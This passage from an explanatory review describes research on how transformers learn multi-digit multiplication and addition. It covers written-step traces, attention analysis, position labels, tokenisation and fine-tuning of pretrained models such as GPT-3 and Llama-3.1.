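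Deng and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, with 808,000 training problems for each size:

| Training method | 4×4 digits | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps, kept at test time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

At 9×9 digits, the model that had stopped writing its steps was 11 times as fast as the one that still wrote them. At 11×11 digits, the model failed without any steps, but when only some were removed, its accuracy was above 70% and it ran four times as fast.

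Nye and colleagues had also taught a model the steps and then retrained it to answer directly, but found no benefit. They tested addition with different models, so the comparison is loose, but their result fits the idea that the steps have to be removed gradually.

The table shows that a transformer can multiply nine-digit numbers in reversed order without writing out any steps. Deng and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single size, so the table does not show length generalisation. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the method could help direct multiplication extend to longer numbers, but their own multiplication experiments used written steps.

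### What a successful model stores

Bai and colleagues examined the internals of a model trained by this method to find out what ordinary training misses. They chose four-digit multiplication, with operands and answers reversed, because it was the smallest problem on which ordinary training failed and gradual removal worked. Their model had two layers with four attention heads each and reached 100% exact match after training from random weights on 80,800 problems. The same network trained only on direct answers got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer version did no better.

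The successful model divides the work between its two layers. While it reads the question and writes the first digits of the answer, each head in the first layer attends to at most two digits, usually one from each operand. The vector at that position then holds information about the pair. When the model writes a later digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs. For the hundreds digit, `c_2`, these include:

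| Position in the text | Pairs stored there by the first layer |
|---|---|
| `b_0` | `a_2` and `b_0` |
| `b_2` | `a_1` and `b_1`; `a_0` and `b_2` |
| `c_0` | `a_1` and `b_0`; `a_0` and `b_1` |

The first two rows contain the three partial products in column 2. The last row contains the two from column 1, which the model needs to work out the carry. The source of `a_0 × b_0`, which has little effect on the hundreds digit, is less clear. Bai and colleagues call the pattern an attention tree because it gathers many digits through a few small branches. Each first-layer head stores a weighted sum of two digit vectors, not their product, so a later part of the network must multiply the digits.

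Two other tests support this. Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time. In the successful model, each change affected all the answer digits that should depend on that operand digit. In the failed model, changing some of the earlier operand digits did not affect the middle answer digits. They also trained linear probes to predict the running sum `t_k`, and these were much more accurate on the successful model.

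With ordinary training, the model soon learns `c_0`, `c_1` and `c_7`, and later `c_2`, but never `c_3` to `c_6`. The only errors left to reduce are in these four digits, yet those errors stop falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model has settled into a local optimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference.

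To test this, they trained two heads in the two-layer model's second layer to predict the running sum for each column while the model learnt to write that column's digit. They added the error in this prediction to the usual training loss. The model then reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. It learnt the outer digits first, as before, but then learnt the middle ones too, finishing with `c_5`. It formed a similar attention tree, along with one head that attended to all the relevant digits at once.

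The running sum is a good target because it determines both the digit to write and the carry, which can't be fully worked out from the written digit alone. But someone has to calculate this intermediate result for every training example, so the model still gets help with the steps even though it doesn't write them out.

Bai and colleagues trained and tested only on 4×4-digit problems, so their experiments explain how a model learns, or fails to learn, multiplication at a fixed length. The attention tree would probably not extend to longer numbers, because it stores particular digit pairs at particular positions and has no place for the nine new pairs that a fifth digit in each number would add.

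### How firm is the barrier at four digits?

Other models have got further than Bai and colleagues' ordinarily trained model. Deng and colleagues' direct-answer model scored 29% on 4×4 problems, perhaps because it was pretrained and had ten times as many training examples. Their comparison also lists MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model, at 95%.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, made a much smaller change by putting a space between the digits. They trained six-layer models on a million 4×4 problems in plain order, with direct answers. The only run without spaces got 1% of answers right, while three runs with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78%. Both formats used the same number of examples, so the amount of data cannot explain the gap.

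Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because each one gives the model a position used only to prepare the next digit. In the usual format, the vector at a digit must both represent that digit and predict the next one. They tested part of this idea by copying the vector at the space before the thousands digit from one problem into another with a different carry. Copying the vector after the fifth of the six layers changed the answer digit to match the copied carry in 84% of cases. The two problems had the same sum of partial products in nearly every case, so the vector might represent the running sum instead of the carry alone.

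The model again learnt the middle digits last, and most of the remaining errors were in those digits, usually off by one. With spaces, the middle digits were therefore still the hardest part of the problem, but the model could learn them even with the digits in plain order. Satariyan and colleagues did not test any other length.

### Laying the products out on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long distances between dependent digits in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a network that must process them in a fixed number of steps. A person doing long multiplication on paper works only with neighbouring digits. Wei therefore rejects the explanation that multiplication is hard because distant digits depend on each other.

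Wei's alternative is a grid for binary numbers. The cell in row i and column j starts with the partial product `a_i × b_j`, and extra rows of zeros below leave room for the carries. At every step, each value outside the first column moves one cell down and one to the left, which brings partial products of the same place value together in the first column. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below.

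Here is 3×3, or 11×11 in binary, with the units in the top row:

| Row | Start, second column | Start, first column | Step 1, first column | Step 2, first column | Step 3, first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Read from the bottom, the final column is 1001, which is 9. At each step, a cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours.

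To learn this rule, Wei used a neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly applies the same small calculation to every cell. It had 321 parameters and trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length, without a mistake. Wei tested 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths, and all ten training runs succeeded.

Five other networks received the same grids: three small transformers with different position encodings, a Mamba model and a simple network that processed each cell separately. All learnt to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading over more cells as the grid grows. The layout is therefore not enough by itself, and Wei claims that the layout and the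 network have to suit each other.

Wei's result depends on a good deal of help:

- The grid already contains every partial product, in a place that fixes which column it belongs to. The network never has to find two digits and multiply them.
- Training shows the network the correct next grid for random intermediate states, so it learns from individual steps of a known method.
- The number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. A 4,096-bit multiplication took 4,106 steps on a grid of about 34 million cells.
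- All the numbers are binary. Wei expects a decimal version to need a more elaborate encoding but to remain local, and did not test one.

The experiment supports Wei's narrower point that multiplication can be done without long-range dependency, given a suitable layout and method of computation. It does not refute Bai and colleagues, who studied transformers that read digits in a line and answer directly. Wei accepts that the dependency is real for those models. The experiment also doesn't show how a language model, which normally receives numbers as text, could convert that text into the grid.

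### When both numbers get longer

Until late 2024, most of transformers' progress on longer multiplication came from lengthening one number while keeping the other short, which limits the number of partial products in each column. Position coupling, which labels digits by place value, let models that answer directly generalise from 40 digits to 100 or more when the second number had two digits. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), Hou and colleagues used traces modelled on a Turing machine to generalise from 50 digits to 100, with second numbers of one or three digits.

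The group behind position coupling extended both numbers at once by combining labels with a trace, as it had done for sums of many numbers. For 37×925=34225, the full text is:

```
37*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243
```

The first part of the trace multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting with the 5. The results are 185, 074 and 333, which are written in reverse as 581, 470 and 333. The second part adds them one at a time, shifting each by the right number of places, which gives running totals of 185, 925 and 34225.

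Splitting the multiplication this way restores the conditions under which reversed order works well. When a model multiplies by a single digit, each column has one partial product and the carry is at most 8, so the digit just written is again enough to recover the carry. In the second part, the model adds only two numbers at a time. Neither part requires the model to combine a growing list of products in one prediction.

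The model still has to find the right digits, so Cho and colleagues give each token three labels. One matches places in the first number with places in the partial results. Another shows which digit of the second number each partial result belongs to, and the last lines up the shifted results for addition. They trained six-layer models on numbers of up to 10 digits each and took the median of four runs:

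| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| No trace, with any of three position methods | Failed even at trained sizes, apart from labels when one number was short |
| Trace with FIRE or no position encoding | Some success up to about 12×12 digits |
| Trace with labels | At least 78.55% at every size up to 20×15 digits |

This is a counterexample to Dziri and colleagues' claim that writing out the steps cannot help transformers generalise. GPT-3 learnt a trace with easy steps but had no labels to help it find the digits of a larger problem. The models also differ in size and training, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but Cho and colleagues found in their own comparison that the same trace generalises much less far without labels.

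As with sums of many numbers, someone has to design the trace and the labels for the task. The trace also grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Multiplying a 20-digit number by a 15-digit number takes 869 tokens after the first equals sign, although the answer has at most 35 digits.

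## Do the findings hold for pretrained language models?

Most of the models described so far learnt arithmetic from random starting weights. Pretraining has already exposed a language model to many sums in ordinary text, almost all in the plain format. The model's tokens often hold several digits, and its designers chose its position encoding before anyone tried to teach it a new way to add. It can also reason at length before it answers, or use a calculator.

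Pretrained models have the same difficulties as small ones, but some of the remedies don't work for them. Reversed output and new position encodings can make a pretrained model worse, whereas detailed traces have usually helped.

### Unlearning the plain format

Lee and colleagues first tested how the format a NanoGPT model has already learnt affects its later training. They trained models on three-digit sums in one of their four formats, then on four-digit sums in the same format or a different one. The models learnt fastest when the format stayed the same. Those that had started with detailed traces had the most difficulty switching to another format.

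A 2023 study fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3, from Ada (the smallest) to Davinci (the largest). Each model was trained on 1,000 examples of one operation in one format, then tested on 1,000 new problems of the same kind. The scores are therefore in-distribution, and the models are now old.

| Model | Operation | Before fine-tuning | Plain | Reversed | Short trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
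| Davinci | Addition | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Davinci | Subtraction | 0.1% | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |
| Curie | Addition | 0.0% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Curie | Subtraction | 0.1% | 24.1% | 6% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| Ada | Addition | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Ada | Subtraction | 0.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 81.5% |

Detailed traces did best in every row. Reversal helped with addition but hurt subtraction at all three sizes. Lee and colleagues suspect that it hurt subtraction because GPT-3 had to "unlearn" the plain format, but GPT-3 would have had to do that for addition too.

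The nature of subtraction may explain part of the difference. In 368−127=241 and 128−367=−239, the units digits being subtracted are the same, 8 and 7, but the answers end in 1 and 9. A model that writes the units digit first must first determine which number is larger, so reversal simplifies subtraction less than addition. NanoGPT, trained from scratch, still did better at subtraction with reversed answers. Perhaps reversal helps subtraction too little to outweigh what GPT-3 learned in pretraining.

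The large gain in addition may also overstate the benefit of reversing the digits. Oddly, Davinci scored 34% on plain addition and 84.8% on plain subtraction, so the baseline for addition may be unusually low. The reversed format also included the dollar signs that had helped NanoGPT.

A later experiment found that reversal hurt addition as well. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of 41 number tasks, with and without changes to the format. These are its scores on adding whole numbers:

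| Version of the model | 1–4 digits | 5–8 digits | 9–14 digits | 15–20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 95% | 38% | 6% | 2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 65% | 12% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned with one digit per token | 93% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned with one digit per token, numbers reversed | 40% | 20% | 4% | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in reversal, which cut accuracy on the shortest sums from 93% to 40%. The most obvious difference from GPT-3 is that Llama could already add short numbers in the plain format, so its accuracy had much further to fall than that of Davinci, which scored 2% before fine-tuning. Llama also had to learn 41 tasks at once, and Yang, Hu and colleagues seem to have reversed the operands as well as the answers. No experiment tests these explanations separately.

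*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists training from scratch as a requirement for the reversed format. The GPT-3 results suggest that this requirement is too strict for addition, at least when the model starts out poor at it. The paper also points out that the answer's digits have to be put back in normal order before people can use it.

A model can make mistakes when it reverses digits itself. *RevOrder* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve word problems with reversed calculations, writing each reversed number between at signs, so that @97@ means 79. In one example, the model solved an equation correctly in reversed order, then failed to reverse the result.

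### Tokens that hold several digits

Llama-2 gives each digit its own token. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 instead cut numbers into groups of three, starting from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end. This makes it harder to match digits by place. Here is 1234+567=1801 with the groups cut from each end:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
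| From the left | `123` `4` | `567` | `180` `1` |
| From the right | `1` `234` | `567` | `1` `801` |

When the digits in 1234 + 567 are grouped from the left, the token `123` stands for 123 tens and `567` for 567 ones, so the model cannot simply add them. Adding a digit to the first number changes the place value of its first token again. With grouping from the right, the last token always covers the hundreds, tens and units. The model can then add 234 and 567 to get 801, as it would add two digits in a column.

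Yang, Hu and colleagues report that Singh and Strouse (2024) improved the performance of Llama-3 and GPT-4 just by switching to right-to-left digit grouping. The carries and the number of layers stay the same, so the gain is evidence that pretrained models also have trouble matching digits by place value.

Results from a task of choosing the larger of two numbers suggest the same thing. Yang, Hu and colleagues expected the task to be harder when both numbers had the same length and began with the same digits, because a model has to compare more digits. The language models they tested did better on these pairs than on ordinary ones, which often differed in length. The digits of equal-length numbers are already lined up, which may matter more than the extra comparisons.

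Another drawback of larger tokens is that they enlarge the column rule's table. With three digits per token, each token has 1,000 possible values, so the table grows from 200 cases to two million. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained 900-million-parameter models from scratch on numbers of up to eight digits, grouping the digits from the right into tokens of one, two or three. One digit per token gave the best accuracy at trained lengths and, by a wide margin, on longer numbers. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, accuracy with larger groups improved but never exceeded accuracy with single digits.

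This advantage did not carry over to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with one digit per token made it slightly less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did, probably because it had learnt about numbers from three-digit tokens.

### Replacing the position encoding

Yang, Hu and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on numbers of up to eight digits. Like Kazemnejad and colleagues, they found that rotary encoding did poorly on longer inputs. Models with no position encoding, or with ALiBi, which weakens attention as the distance between tokens grows, did better.

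Rotary encoding did have an advantage at trained lengths. With only a million training examples, rotary models got 97% of the digits right in eight-digit sums, compared with 78% for models with no encoding and 23% for those with ALiBi. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a shortcut tied to length is easy to learn with rotary encoding and harder to learn with the other two methods.

Removing the rotary encoding from Llama-3.1-8B during fine-tuning reduced its accuracy to 67% on sums of 1–4 digits and 4% on sums of 5–8 digits. The researchers then also reversed the numbers and used one digit per token, a combination that should work best for a model trained from scratch. Accuracy recovered to 89% and 35%, still slightly below Llama's scores before any fine-tuning.

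Yang, Hu and colleagues also compared number formats in models trained from scratch. Reversing the digits, padding with zeros and doing both all improved addition by similar amounts. They infer that reversal mainly helps models line up the digits and helps only a little with carries. Their evidence is weak, because the tests used numbers with only eight to ten digits, and random sums of that length rarely contain long carry chains.

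Index hints, which had worked well for Zhou, Alon and colleagues, made things worse here. These are the scores of 100-million-parameter models trained on up to eight digits:

| Format | 9 digits | 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 32% |
| Plain with hints | 41% | 1% |
| Reversed | 100% | 80% |
| Reversed with hints | 93% | 6% |

Training length may explain the disagreement, since Zhou, Alon and colleagues' method also failed to extend when the training sums were this short.

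### Nearby examples or a general rule

Lee and colleagues removed some numbers entirely from NanoGPT's training data without lowering its accuracy. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, instead removed a block of neighbouring sums. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, leaving out the 441 pairs in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The remaining data covered more than 95% of the pairs, and a random split with less training data had given 100% accuracy. Yet the model failed on sums near the middle of the missing block and answered correctly only near its edges.

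In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a sum containing a number left out of training still had close neighbours in the training data. The model could have relied on those neighbours, so the two results do not conflict. When Hu and colleagues shrank the held-out block to pairs within five of 50+50, GPT-2 got every sum right.

Writing out the steps changed which sums a GPT-2 model got wrong. With traces, it could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The training data left out every sum with a 4 in both tens places. The model could still learn 4+4=8 from the units column, but no carry ever enters that column, so 4+4+1 never appeared in training.

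Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models recall cases instead of applying rules, with or without traces. But the model with traces had reused a step from one column in another, which is more than recalling whole sums. The cases it recalled were small pieces of the column rule, and it failed when one of them was missing. Hu and colleagues also found broadly similar gaps in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

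### Traces that follow a program

According to Lee and colleagues, Anil and colleagues suggested in 2022 that models could handle problems outside their training distribution only with a combination of fine-tuning, prompting and traces. Prompting may do less than it seems to. In one of Lee and colleagues' NanoGPT experiments, putting a solved sum before the question raised accuracy, but a sum with a wrong answer helped almost as much. The example apparently showed the model what kind of text to write rather than how to add.

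Hu and colleagues tried to teach the method through rule-following fine-tuning, in which the prompt includes a short Python program for column addition. The model's trace quotes each line of the program before carrying it out, then gives the variables' new values. An ordinary trace might contain `7+6+0`, leaving the model to learn that the last number is the carry. In the program, the line `total=digit1+digit2+carry` labels the carry explicitly.

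They trained models on sums of one to five digits and tested them on longer ones:

| Model | Training examples | Test length | Accuracy with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | About 500,000 | 9 digits | 91.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 12 digits | Over 95% |

Llama-2 scored below 40% with ordinary traces on the same task. Unlike the GPT-3 and Llama-3.1 experiments, this one clearly tests generalisation to sums longer than those in the fine-tuning data, although the models may have seen longer sums in pretraining. GPT-3.5 may have needed so few examples because it could already read programs. Other comparisons by Hu and colleagues also suggest that stronger models need fewer examples.

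The remaining errors resemble NanoGPT's dropped digits. The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes carried it out wrongly. For example, a model might remove two digits from the list 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7 when told to remove only the last one. These errors became more frequent as the numbers grew.

With only 100 training examples, GPT-3.5 did worse with ordinary traces than with direct answers. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the change of order, since the traces start from the units and GPT-3.5 normally wrote the highest digit first. With 5,000 examples the traces worked much better. This fits the GPT-3 results, where an unfamiliar format could hurt performance but a sufficiently detailed trace overcame the problem.

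*Beyond Single-Task* (2025) extended the method by training models to follow programs for many tasks before teaching them a new one. Addition was not among the earlier tasks, but after fine-tuning on sums of one to five digits, the paper's 32-billion-parameter model scored 95% on 30-digit sums.

The preliminary training seems to help mainly by getting models to repeat a step the right number of times. Without it, models often left a loop too early or kept repeating it until they reached their output limit. With it, these errors were less common. The gain also appeared when the researchers compared models before they had fully learnt the new task, so a better fit to the training examples does not explain it. *Beyond Single-Task* found similar benefits when it replaced the Python program with rules in ordinary English.

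These traces are long and slow to generate. Yang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow programs and allowed 2,000 tokens for each problem. The model added decimals of five and six digits perfectly, but the trace for seven digits exceeded the limit. Answering with a trace took about 17 times as long as answering directly. This delay hardly matters for a single long sum, but a financial report may need hundreds of small calculations.

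### Longer lists of numbers

Zhao and colleagues tested larger models and found the same learning order they had seen in small NanoGPT models. NanoGPT models with up to 100 million parameters still learnt the highest digits of a sum first, and so did Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, during fine-tuning. Traces that grouped the digits by place value changed the order but did not make the models learn the digits from right to left.

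They also tested ten openly available language models on word problems, without further training. They took 50 problems that involve adding several quantities and lengthened them with up to six extra clauses. For example, a story about a shopkeeper selling DVDs might continue with another group of customers, each buying two. All ten models, including those trained specifically for mathematics, became less accurate as the number of clauses grew.

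A common mistake was to leave a quantity out of the final sum or count one twice. The numbers did not get longer, so this differs from the length generalisation that most of the addition experiments measure. Still, the mistakes resemble losing track of position in a list. Cho and colleagues' small models avoided that problem with labels that linked each number to a running total.

### Answers at once, after reasoning and with a calculator

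Published scores for large general-purpose models depend heavily on how much a model is allowed to write before its answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer immediately, while *Beyond Single-Task* compared its own model with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model and date | How it answered | Length of the numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | At once | 1–4 digits | Nearly 100% |
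| GPT-4o, August 2024 | At once | 5–8 digits | 80% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | At once | 9–14 digits | About 40% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | At once | 15–20 digits | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | After written reasoning | 30 digits | 72% |
| Fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, 2025 | With a program to follow | 30 digits | 95% |

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so these figures from 2024 and 2025 don't show what leading models can do in late 2026. The comparison between the last two rows is also uneven, because one model had just been trained on addition and the other had not.

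GPT-4o's accuracy fell gradually rather than collapsing suddenly as the small models' accuracy did. This may be because pretraining data has no single maximum length, and long numbers just become rarer. Its wrong answers usually had about the right number of digits, so it had more trouble with the digits themselves than with stopping too early. When asked for the digit at a given place in a very long number, GPT-4o was right only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

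Even scores for direct answers are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues report 46.2% for GPT-3.5 on 15-digit sums, well above the newer GPT-4o's 15% on 15–20 digits. This may be partly because the GPT-4o test included longer numbers and usually paired numbers of different lengths. When a model groups digits from the left, the groups in numbers of different lengths often do not line up.

A calculator avoids most of these difficulties because the model no longer has to work out carries or match columns. The model still has to copy both numbers into the calculator and copy the result back, and a single dropped digit makes the answer wrong. Yang, Hu and colleagues left calculators out of their tests because calling a tool takes time, and because they think a generally intelligent system should be able to handle numbers without one.
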